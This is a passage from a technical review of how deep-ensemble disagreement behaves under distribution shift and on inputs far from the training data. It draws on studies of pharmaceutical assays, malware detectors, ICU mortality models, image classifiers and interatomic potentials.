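*Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large study of uncertainty over time in this group, measured calibration but not disagreement. It used 15 assays (laboratory tests of chemical compounds) from the drug company AstraZeneca, each with about 5,000 to 92,000 compounds. The models predict whether a compound will pass a threshold in the assay, such as being soluble enough.

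They sorted each assay's compounds by date and divided them into five equal periods. They trained the networks on the first one, two or three periods, tuned them on the next, and tested them on the one after that. The deep ensembles had 25 members.

Seven of the assays each measure the effect on one biological target. Chemists working on a target move from one family of compounds to another, so both the compounds and the share that passed changed a lot over time. The other eight assays measure general properties such as solubility and toxicity, which many projects need, and their data changed less.

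The ensemble's advantage was clearest where the shift was small. On the general assays, the ensemble was among the best-calibrated methods in 13 of the 24 combinations of assay and training period, and a single network was in 5. On the target assays, the ensemble was among the best in 13 of 21 and the single network in 11. Friesacher and colleagues suspect that the changing share of compounds that pass is the cause, and they question whether an ensemble is worth the extra computation for data like these.

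The near-tie could mean that the members hardly disagreed on the later compounds. The models were also scored by cross-entropy, which penalises low probabilities for the correct class. An ensemble's cross-entropy can't be worse than the average of its members', and it improves on that average more when the members' probabilities for the correct class vary more. By this score, the ensemble and the single network were each among the best in 13 of the 21 target combinations.

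But the counts include any method that did not differ significantly from the best one, and the results of single networks varied widely between runs on some target assays. On the smallest of these, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.065 over ten runs, compared with at most 0.013 on any general assay. A method with such noisy results can tie with the ensemble without being as good. The variation may even mean that the networks disagreed more on that assay, but it has only about 1,000 test compounds, so its scores would be noisier anyway. Comparing the predictions of the 25 members would show which explanation is right.

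### Two years of Android apps

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, came closest to the experiment described at the start of this section. They trained Android malware detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. They paired four kinds of detector with several ways of estimating uncertainty, including a deep ensemble of ten networks.

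Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on malicious and on harmless apps, fell significantly over the two years. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in Android and in the apps written for it. For three of the four kinds of detector, the ensemble was more accurate than a single network in the first several months, but its advantage then shrank.

They defined two measures of disagreement, the standard deviation of the members' probabilities and mutual information. But they plotted these measures only for 2,000 apps from another collection. Both were closely related to total uncertainty there, so they used total uncertainty alone for the later apps.

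Even so, their results limit how much the members can have disagreed. Mutual information is one part of total uncertainty, so it can't be larger than the total. Most of the later apps had low total uncertainty under every deep ensemble, so their mutual information must also have been low, even though balanced accuracy had dropped.

Disagreement may still have risen. Li and colleagues plotted total uncertainty for the two years together, so it could have started very low in 2015 and grown. Also, about 90% of the apps are harmless, so a sharp rise in disagreement on the malicious ones would barely change the plot. A plot of mutual information by month, with separate curves for malicious and harmless apps, would show whether the members began to disagree on the malware they missed.

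## Inputs far from anything in the training data

A classifier trained on ten kinds of animal will assign one of those ten labels even to a photograph of a bridge. Every possible answer is wrong, so disagreement is useful here only for separating such images from familiar ones. By the usual argument, it should do this well, because the training data constrain the ensemble members least on inputs far from that data.

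Disagreement can still stay low on these inputs. As in the earlier two-class examples, mutual information is close to zero both when all members confidently predict the same class and when all are equally unsure. When all are unsure, total uncertainty still rises, so even one member's entropy would flag the image, but no score would flag it when all confidently agree.

Ensemble members may have been uncertain but in agreement on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Ovadia and colleagues found high total uncertainty there, while Fort and colleagues found that divergence between members reached at most 5% of its maximum. Confident agreement is easiest to understand in ReLU networks, because their behavior can be derived mathematically as an input moves further from the training data.

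### Confidence along a straight line

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, and then it outputs that input. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the whole network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. Each pattern of active and inactive units therefore has its own region of inputs and its own formula, and the number of regions is finite.

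Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to work out what happens when one multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input then moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never comes back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the network's raw output for class $k$, called a logit, is

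$$z_k = \alpha s_k + a_k,$$

where the slope $s_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If class $j$ has the steepest slope, its probability is

$$p_j=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq j} e^{-\alpha (s_j-s_k)+a_k-a_j}}.$$

Every exponent tends to minus infinity as $\alpha$ grows, so $p_j$ tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear formula up to a constant. If all the logits are divided by a constant, as in temperature scaling, the network still becomes confident, but further out.

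Each ensemble member has its own slopes, so each ends up certain of some class, and the members disagree if those classes differ. Suppose there are two classes and two members, and the difference between a member's two logits is $0.5t$ for member A and $0.8t$ for member B, where $t$ is the distance along the line. The table shows the probability each member gives to the first class, the resulting ensemble variance, and the variance if B's slope had the opposite sign. The last column is for members that predict a number instead, with outputs $0.5t$ and $0.8t$.

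| Distance $t$ | Member A | Member B | Variance, same sign | Variance, opposite signs | Gap between numerical predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.690 | 0.0023 | 0.049 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.0051 | 0.159 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.0017 | 0.411 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9933 | 0.9997 | 0.00002 | 0.493 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.9999999 | about 0 | 0.500 | 6.0 |

When the slopes have the same sign, the variance rises a little, peaks at around $t=2$ and then falls toward zero. By $t=20$, both members give the same class a probability above 0.9999, although their logits are further apart than at any smaller $t$. When the signs differ, the variance rises to 0.5, the maximum for two members. In regression, the gap between predictions keeps growing because no softmax limits it.

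With more members, the scores far along the line depend only on how the votes split, because each member's own entropy falls to zero and mutual information becomes equal to total uncertainty. For five members, both scores are 0 bits if all choose the same class, 0.72 bits if one dissents, 0.97 bits if they split three to two, and 2.32 bits if each chooses a different class. Members that rely on the same shortcut, or that started from the same pretrained network, are more likely to choose the same class.

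### How far is far?

Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move arbitrarily far along a line, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how far an input has to move, they multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

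Most of these scaled images are invalid because their pixel values fall outside the allowed range. After the values were clipped to that range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Meaningless images within the allowed range can therefore also receive high confidence, at least if they were built to do so.

On unfamiliar images that had not been scaled, the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 0.83 for the noise images, 0.80 for SVHN and 0.76 for CIFAR-100, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. Its confidence was too high on all the unfamiliar images but lower than on familiar ones, so even a single network's confidence gave some sign that the images were unfamiliar. These experiments used individual networks, so they show how confident an ensemble member would be but not whether other members would choose the same class.

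Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise. They added noise images to every batch of real images, altered the noise to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise to 0.10, which means an even spread of probability across the ten classes. Members of an ensemble of such networks would barely disagree on noise, because they would all predict this even spread, but the ensemble's total uncertainty would be close to the maximum. Reducing overconfidence can therefore make an ensemble safer while making disagreement a worse detector of unfamiliar inputs.

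The specially trained CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled noise, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, unlike ReLU networks, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data, because their outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples. In an ensemble of these networks, every member would therefore be uncertain on such inputs.

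### Medical records with one value out of range

Measurements in a table often have no fixed range, since a misplaced decimal point or wrong unit can make a value a thousand times too large. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the argument to this case by letting one feature grow without limit while the others stay the same. They proved that the highest class probability, ensemble variance, total uncertainty and mutual information then converge to fixed values. The proof requires every logit to depend on every feature in the region where each member ends up.

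Ulmer and Cinà conclude that ensembles of ReLU classifiers cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs with these scores. The theorem shows only that the scores stop changing with distance, which is a weaker claim because a score can settle at a high value as well as a low one. For the members with opposite signs in the table above, the variance settles at 0.5, which any sensible threshold would catch. The theorem does not establish how often members end up on the same side, which Ulmer and Cinà expect to depend on how diverse the members are.

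A toy dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes illustrates the theorem. An ordinary ensemble's variance was constant over large areas that stretched away from the data. The plot for an anchored ensemble, whose training pulls each member towards its own random set of weights, was less uniform. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the ordinary ensemble's plot shows variance and the anchored ensemble's plot shows mutual information.

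A test on hospital data gives a better idea of how often members fall on the same side. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of each stay. They used two datasets: MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. They summarised 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood glucose, as 588 features per stay.

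In one experiment, a randomly chosen feature was multiplied by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set, and each uncertainty score was judged by how well it separated the altered records from the originals. This was repeated with 100 different features for each factor. For most methods, including the ordinary ensemble, detection became harder as the factor grew, although larger changes should be easier to detect. The average AUC fell far below the 0.5 of random guessing.

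An AUC below 0.5 means that the altered records tended to receive lower uncertainty than the real ones, so uncertainty was worse than chance at flagging them. This is expected from the straight-line argument if members usually choose the same class. The huge value dominates every member's output, so an absurd record gets a confident prediction, as an unusually clear case would. The result held for standard deviation and mutual information as well as total uncertainty, which rules out uncertainty shared by the members as the main explanation.

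The anchored ensemble's scores, however, did not collapse. Ulmer and colleagues think this is because the anchors push the members towards different solutions, so that their errors far from the data overlap less. The anchored ensemble predicted deaths slightly less well than the ordinary ensemble, with an AUC of 0.837 on MIMIC-III and 0.832 on eICU, against 0.847 on both. The other neural method whose scores did not collapse, a network with random weights, predicted deaths much less well (AUC 0.628 on MIMIC-III). Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its predictions disagreed with one another because it had not fitted the data.

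Two simple models of the inputs also detected the altered records. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild records and rebuilds strange ones badly. Checking that each value lies in a plausible range would probably also have caught these records, without any neural network. The test is still informative, because an ensemble that misses a value 10,000 times too large does not protect against such errors.

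Ulmer and colleagues then tested more realistic groups of patients. They removed one group at a time from the training data, such as newborns, emergency admissions or people with epilepsy, and checked whether the uncertainty scores flagged the missing group. In MIMIC-III, every model could identify newborns, whose records differed most from the rest, but all failed on the other groups. The failure matters most for emergency admissions, because models trained without them predicted their deaths significantly worse than those of other patients and detected them barely better than chance.

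Finally, they treated each dataset as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. The records from the two datasets hardly overlapped when plotted together, yet the ensembles did not reliably tell them apart. The anchored ensemble detected the unfamiliar data well when trained on MIMIC-III and tested on eICU, but not the other way round. Low disagreement did no harm here, since the mortality predictions transferred well between the datasets and a warning would have wrongly suggested that the model was failing.

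### Photographs of unknown classes

Photographs of unknown objects produce the other kind of low disagreement. Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks with different random seeds and used ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, as the familiar data. They tested how well several scores separated these images from those in nine datasets that contained none of the 200 classes. These included ImageNet photographs of similar objects, iNaturalist plants, textures, microscope images of bowel cancer, colonoscopy video frames and pure noise.

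The main measure is the false-positive rate, which is the share of one group of images (familiar or unfamiliar) misclassified at the threshold that correctly classifies 95% of the other group. The rate is 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for random guessing. The table also gives the AUC, which is 50% for random guessing. All figures are percentages.

| Score | False positives, mean of nine datasets | AUC, mean of nine datasets | False positives, iNaturalist | AUC, iNaturalist |
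|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 62.1 | 86.0 | 59.2 | 89.6 |
| Average member uncertainty | 57.5 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 91.7 |
| Total uncertainty | 58.0 | 88.2 | 57.2 | 91.1 |
| Mutual information | 78.8 | 83.5 | 90.1 | 82.0 |

Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the five networks, is the worst score in every column. It produces far more false positives than a single network's entropy, and on iNaturalist it is close to random at the strict threshold.

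Ensemble members tended to disagree more on unfamiliar images. A random unfamiliar image had higher mutual information, the measure of disagreement, than a random familiar one about 83% of the time (an AUC of about 0.83). But the increase was too small and irregular for disagreement to identify unfamiliar images as well as the members' individual uncertainty did.

Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the members' individual uncertainty about unfamiliar photographs, which limits how high mutual information can go. This can distort the ranking. Suppose two members see a familiar dog that could be either of two breeds and, like the 0.9 pair in the earlier table, confidently choose opposite ones. Mutual information is then 0.53 bits out of a total uncertainty of 1 bit.

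Both members are then given an image of an orchid, which belongs to none of the 200 classes. Each spreads its probability evenly over 20 classes, 16 of which are the same for both. Their average entropy is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits and total uncertainty is 4.52 bits, so mutual information is only 0.20 bits. Total uncertainty ranks the orchid as far stranger than the dog, but mutual information ranks the dog as stranger. Mutual information fails here because it subtracts each member's own uncertainty, which is appropriately high for the orchid.

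Like Abe and colleagues with re-collected test sets, Xia and Bouganis compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average member uncertainty. They also found that mutual information had much the same distribution in both groups. It was slightly higher only on the textures, where total uncertainty detected unfamiliar images better than average member uncertainty. Elsewhere, disagreement either didn't help detection or made it worse. The flat curves for near shift therefore largely carry over to images from unknown classes, at least for this kind of network.

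The exception is ImageNet-O, on which mutual information was the best probability-based score. Its creators chose images from unknown classes that a trained ResNet classified confidently, so a single network's confidence is a poor way to detect them. One network's entropy had a false-positive rate of 80.2%. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members are more confident on these images and therefore have more room to disagree. This makes sense because another network won't necessarily assign the same class to an image that one network confidently misclassifies. They cite a similar finding from machine translation, where disagreement detected cases in which models confidently copied an unfamiliar input instead of translating it.

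Results on ImageNet-O suggest that disagreement helps when members are confidently wrong in different ways. But ImageNet-O is an unusual test because someone would have to look for such images, and it is one of the nine datasets.

Xia and Bouganis offer an explanation other than disagreement for why ensembles detect unfamiliar images better than single networks. They argue that each member makes its own mistakes about which images are unfamiliar, and that averaging the members' scores cancels some of these mistakes. If so, averaging a better score should work better still. They tested this with energy, a score that combines the logits before the softmax turns them into probabilities. One network's energy had a mean false-positive rate of 47.7%, and averaging energy over five networks lowered the rate to 43.4%. Even the single network's energy beat every ensemble score based on probabilities,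 including total uncertainty.

However, larger logits make an input look more familiar under the energy score, so if the largest logit keeps growing along a line, inputs farther along it would look more and more familiar. Good results on photographs don't show that the score would detect a measurement with a misplaced decimal point.

### Numerical predictions beyond the training range

Networks that predict a number have no softmax to make their outputs converge, and the gap of $0.3t$ in the earlier example grows without limit. Spread should therefore flag far-out inputs more reliably in regression than in classification. The spread may not grow as fast as the error, though, because the error depends on the correct answer and the spread doesn't.

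Suppose the correct value in that example is $t^2/10$, which curves upwards while both members continue in straight lines.

| Distance $t$ | Members' predictions | Gap | Correct value | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 and 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 5 and 8 | 3 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10 and 16 | 6 | 40 | 27 |

The gap doubles each time the distance doubles, so it would eventually exceed an alarm threshold. But a user who judged the error by the gap would be reassured at a distance of 5, slightly misled at 10 and badly misled at 20.

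*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested the two questions separately on cars. It trained five networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, using 3,252 designs that were all fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. It then tested the ensemble on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, whose boot sticks out, and 100 estates. The table gives the spread and error for pressure, relative to the fastbacks. The AUC measures how well the average spread over all predicted quantities separates each body style from the fastbacks.

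| Body style | Spread | Error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | 1.007 | 1.037 | 0.562 |
| Estate | 1.108 | 1.346 | 0.883 |

On the estates, the error rose by 35% and the spread by 11%. The ensemble still identified them well, because the fastbacks are so similar that a small, consistent rise stands out. It outperformed both alternatives in the study, a Gaussian process (0.719) and dropout (0.650). The ensemble was close to random at identifying the notchbacks, but the error had hardly risen on them either.

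The spread was already too small on fastbacks, where only 68% of the errors fell within the range that should contain 95%. Multiplying the spread by a factor fitted on 100 other fastbacks raised the share to 95%, and it stayed there on the estates. This is compatible with the lag in the table, because the share covers friction as well as pressure, and friction errors rose much less. The share also counts how many errors fall outside the range, not how large they are. A fixed factor can't remove the lag, since it multiplies the spread on fastbacks and estates alike.

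A new body style is a fairly mild form of extrapolation. The study also tested wing sections at angles outside the training range, but without an ensemble. Uncertainty from both the Gaussian process and dropout rose there, but again by a smaller proportion than their errors did.

The clearest positive result comes from nuclear fusion. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) trained five networks to predict how quickly a plasma's vertical position becomes unstable in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor. The networks' spread had a rank correlation of 0.73 with each input's distance from the centre of the training data, measured in a way that allows for how much the inputs normally vary. Plasmas for SPARC, a newer machine, in the region that required extrapolation had the largest distances and high spread. Error also rose steadily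 with spread. The ensemble therefore put the cases in roughly the right order, which is what a warning needs, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether the spread was large enough.

Results are mixed for turbulence models, which approximate the effects of eddies too small for a flow simulation to resolve. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained networks on one side of the input range and tested them on the other. The ensemble followed the pattern of uncertainty better than the other neural methods, though not as well as an exact Gaussian process. However, it was overconfident at the border of the training data, which inputs reach first as they drift away. Error was not highest at the most distant input, so a score that simply grew with distance would also have been wrong.

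Disagreement can also stay small because the members learn nearly the same function. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested neural networks that take graphs as input, such as a map of roads with traffic sensors. In regression, the variance between members was tiny compared with the variance each member predicted. On shifted data, errors grew, but averaging the members improved the log-loss, a measure of how well the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes, by less than 3%. Averaging would have helped more if the members had disagreed more. The paper calls this epistemic collapse and attributes it to graph networks converging to nearly the same solution from different starting weights.

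### Crystals under compression

Materials scientists train neural networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms, in place of slow quantum calculations. They then use the networks in simulations that can reach arrangements unlike any in the training data. In *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, Kahle and Zipoli (2021) compared the spread of ensemble members' predictions with the ensemble's error in four case studies. They found that ensembles were often overconfident on unfamiliar arrangements and needed separate calibration for each material and network design.

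Calibration can't help if spread and error are unrelated. *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) trained 30 networks on liquid silicon, where their spread was a reasonable guide to the error. On three solid forms of silicon, the spread varied widely as the crystal's volume changed, while the error stayed large and almost constant, so no single factor could convert the spread into the error.

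In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured ensemble spread and error at increasing distances from the training data. They trained ensembles of 100 networks on 90% of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, taken from diamond, graphite and graphene. One ensemble varied only the starting weights, like a standard deep ensemble. The others resampled the training data, used dropout, or took snapshots from a single training run.

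Then they stretched and compressed each crystal by changing the distance between its atoms, and compared the predicted energy with the quantum calculation at every step. The change in spacing gives a scale of distance from the training data, which photographs don't have. The training data already included graphene stretched or compressed by up to 3%, so the first steps were within the training range, for graphene at least.

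The spread rose a little when the ensembles began to extrapolate, but more slowly than the error. As the crystal moved further from the training data, the spread levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. All four kinds of ensemble showed this pattern for all three forms of carbon. For graphite and graphene, the pattern appeared only when Kurniawan and colleagues extended the change in spacing from 10% to 20%, so a test that stopped at 10% would have shown only the rise.

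Diamond gave the worst results. The predicted energy should have risen as the crystal stretched, but it flattened out, and the spread between ensemble members stayed small. Most of the correct values lay more than one standard deviation from the average prediction. On held-out arrangements close to the training data, spread and error were similar in size for most of the ensembles, so an ordinary validation test would have done little to reveal the problem.

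Unlike the networks in the ReLU example, where the gap keeps growing, these networks used the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The final layer adds up these bounded values with fixed weights, which limits how far any member's prediction can go, and therefore the spread. This limit explains why the spread would level off. To see whether it also explains the fall, Kurniawan and colleagues looked at the units in the last hidden layer for graphene.

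At an atomic spacing far outside the training range (a lattice constant of 2.0 Å), the units were all saturated, with outputs at their extremes, and the spread was low. At 2.3 Å, the outputs were more varied and the spread was high. Both results fit the saturation explanation. But the units were also saturated near the normal spacing, where the networks had plenty of training data. Kurniawan and colleagues concluded that saturation alone can't account for the fall in spread, and suggested trying other kinds of unit. They also trained a graph network, SchNet, on the same data. It too was overconfident when it extrapolated, and in some cases its spread levelled off, so the problem isn't confined to one architecture.

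A fall in spread is worse than a slow rise. If spread kept rising, only more slowly than error, a low enough threshold would still catch every input far from the training data. But when spread rises and then falls, the same low value can occur close to the training data, where the prediction is good, and far from it, where the prediction is badly wrong. Because a low spread alone doesn't distinguish these cases, Kurniawan and colleagues recommend checking directly which regions the training data cover.

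## How the choice of members changes the amount of disagreement

Kurniawan and colleagues got similar results however they built their carbon ensembles. How the members are made matters more in image and language tasks, where disagreement on the same shifted data can rise steeply in one ensemble and hardly at all in another.

### Copies that differ only in their seed

Networks trained from scratch with different seeds can diverge a lot, as the ResNet-50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues did on ObjectNet.

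In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues found much less disagreement in ensembles that take less compute to train. To make each of the five members, they took the same large pretrained image classifier, froze everything except the last two layers, and trained those on ImageNet with a different seed. For each image, they counted how many different classes the members predicted, from 1 (all agree) to 5 (no two agree). The average was 1.05 on ordinary ImageNet images, 1.09 on mildly corrupted ones and 1.23 on OpenImages-O, which contains photographs of unknown classes.

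An average of 1.05 means the members disagree on at most 5% of the images. One such network misclassifies 14.6%, so all five must give the same wrong answer on at least 9.6%. On OpenImages-O every prediction is wrong, but the five members agree on at least 77% of the images.

The members make the same mistakes partly because they learn from the same examples, and so have the same gaps. They also tend to learn the same shortcuts. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, networks learn to recognise the grass early because it is easier than recognising the shape of a cow. Once grass predicts the label well, the loss is low and further training teaches them little about the shape. A new seed doesn't change which pattern is easier, so most copies will probably fail on a cow standing on a beach. The BERT runs on HANS were a partial exception, since the seed sometimes determined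 whether a run used a shortcut.

In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) compared members' saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's prediction. On four image datasets, members usually agreed more on images where their maps were more alike.

The overlap is larger when members share a pretrained network. If its frozen layers produce nearly the same features for images of a bridge and a ship, every member's trainable layers receive nearly the same input for both.

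The ImageNet results of Dereka and colleagues may show this effect. They found that the correlation between two members being right on the same image was 0.63 on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 on ImageNet. Given these correlations and the members' error rates, exactly one of two members is right on about 13% of CIFAR-100 images but only 2.4% of ImageNet images. Averaging five members lowered the error from 23.1% to 19.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 25.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks trained with a hundredth of the CIFAR learning rate, which suggests that they started from the same pretrained weights.

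### Fine-tuning one pretrained network many times

Many ensembles now consist of fine-tuned copies of a single foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Mehra and colleagues (2024) asked whether such copies still show agreement-on-the-line. To do so, the copies must agree much less on shifted data than on the original data, because their accuracy also falls.

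They fine-tuned many copies and varied one thing at a time:

- the random starting weights of the new final layer, called the head;
- the order of the training examples;
- the training data, by giving each copy its own random 10%.

For images, they used CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, and usually trained only its head. For text, they fine-tuned all layers of two language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, with a small learning rate.

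Disagreement rose on shifted data when each copy started with its own random head, and agreement fell along nearly the same line as accuracy. When the copies differed only in the order or subset of their training data, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, so two copies agreed about as often on the shifted data as on the original data.

The next table shows how this affects accuracy estimates. Each figure is the line method's average error as a percentage of the true score. SQuAD-Shifts tests question answering on new kinds of text, and SNLI is a set of sentence pairs like those in MNLI.

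| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10-C | SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon reviews | SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit posts | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the head | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The differences are smaller for the language models, probably because fine-tuning every layer lets the copies drift apart in other ways.

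Mehra and colleagues offer no theory for the importance of the head, but a short calculation suggests one. Let $\phi(x)$ be the frozen network's features for input $x$, $w_0$ the head's starting weights for one class and $x_n$ the training inputs. Each training step adds multiples of the training features to the weights, so the final score for that class is

$$w\cdot\phi(x)=w_0\cdot\phi(x)+\sum_n c_n\,\phi(x_n)\cdot\phi(x),$$

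where the numbers $c_n$ depend on the training run. If the features of a shifted input point in a direction that the training features hardly cover, the sum is small and $w_0\cdot\phi(x)$ dominates. Copies with different heads then give different scores, while copies with the same head give nearly the same score, whatever order they saw the data in. This fits the PACS results, where pairs that differed only in their heads disagreed more under almost every shift.

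Training from scratch removes this dependence. When Mehra and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, varying any of the three sources produced agreement-on-the-line under snow corruption. Earlier work on networks trained from scratch found that, on in-distribution data, different data subsets cause more disagreement than different starting weights do. That ranking evidently doesn't hold for lightly fine-tuned networks on shifted data.

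Random heads don't make agreement reliable under every shift. Under Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, the line method's estimates were off by 66%, compared with 43% for a confidence threshold. On ImageNet with the same noise, the errors were 50% and 13%. Mehra and colleagues left these cases out of their main comparison because the agreement lines fitted less well. A user could also check that fit without labels.

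Starting from different pretrained models also makes the copies differ. Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned eleven language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families. Pairs built on different base models also showed agreement-on-the-line in classification and question answering, even when the models wrote out their answers. The models all lay on one accuracy line, perhaps because their pretraining texts were similar. Pretrained image models often lie on different lines, so mixing them could break the pattern.

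### Different architectures and larger networks

Members with different architectures usually disagree more. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of four models with the same architecture to about 1,500 ensembles of four models with different architectures but similar performance. It measured diversity by the Jensen gap, the members' average loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. The gap is zero when all members make the same prediction. Calculating it requires labels, but it correlates highly with other measures of diversity.

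Among ensembles whose members were equally good, those that mixed architectures generally had a larger gap, on the original test sets as well as on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C. But the gap shrank as the members improved. The best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks and had very little diversity, even on shifted data. The strongest networks are also the ones people most want to deploy, so mixing architectures adds the least disagreement where it would be most likely to be used.

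The members' size has a similar effect. When Abe and colleagues made the members wider or deeper, diversity grew at first, then shrank once the networks were large enough. In a simpler model that allows an exact comparison, diversity peaked at the size where a member could just fit all its training data.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposed that a wide network behaves like an average over many smaller ones. Averages differ less than the things averaged. If one groups independently trained networks into sets of $k$ and compares the sets' average predictions, then at every input

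$$\text{variance between sets}=\frac{\text{variance between single networks}}{k}.$$

With $k=12$, disagreement falls to a twelfth. The same formula applies to familiar and shifted inputs, so the rise in disagreement from one to the other is smaller in absolute terms but unchanged as a ratio.

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into sets of 1 to 12, each giving one prediction. As the sets grew, the mutual information between the sets on SVHN images fell towards zero. It also became slightly worse at separating SVHN from CIFAR-10 images. Part of the loss in separation may come from the experiment's design, since 24 networks make only two sets of 12, and a spread estimated from two predictions is noisy.

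Kirsch then trained ensembles of ten ordinary networks of different widths on handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed similar, but mutual information fell as width increased, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. The gap between the average mutual information on clothing and on digits also shrank, although mutual information separated the two slightly better. A threshold chosen to flag clothing with narrow networks would therefore miss it with wide ones, even though clothing still tends to score higher than digits. In a related study that Kirsch cites, however, detection got significantly worse when such networks were trained on CIFAR-10.

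These results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. He also links the hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all members converge to the same function. But under the formula from He and colleagues, members differ even at infinite width unless the networks' outputs before training are negligible.

If a wide network contains many smaller ones, it should be possible to extract them. Kirsch trained masks that selected ten different parts of one wide network. Together, the ten parts had almost as much mutual information as a real ensemble of the same width. But their total uncertainty was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy, so the recovered disagreement had little practical value in this test.

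### Forcing members to disagree

Because large networks trained independently have little diversity, many researchers have added a reward for disagreement to the training loss. Abe and colleagues tested four versions of this term in 574 ensembles of small and large image classifiers, rewarding disagreement in some and penalizing it in others.

| Change to training | Small networks | Large networks |
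|---|---|---|
| Reward disagreement | better in 73% of 86 ensembles | worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Penalise disagreement | worse in 56% of 82 ensembles | similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy with standard training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2% with a strong one. Results on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same trends, so the extra diversity didn't improve accuracy under near shift either.

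Abe and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct. Members can differ on those inputs only if at least one of them gets worse. The invented example below gives the probabilities that three members assign to the correct class. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the average probability.

| Case | Members' probabilities | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
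|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| The same input, with forced diversity | 0.98, 0.98, 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Unsure | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 0.92 |
| The same input, with forced diversity | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.92 |

A small increase in diversity makes the ensemble's loss twelve times as large on the confident input, while a much larger increase leaves the loss unchanged on the uncertain input. In the uncertain case, the members' predictions move in opposite directions, so their average stays the same. Small networks make more uncertain predictions, so they can benefit more from diversity.

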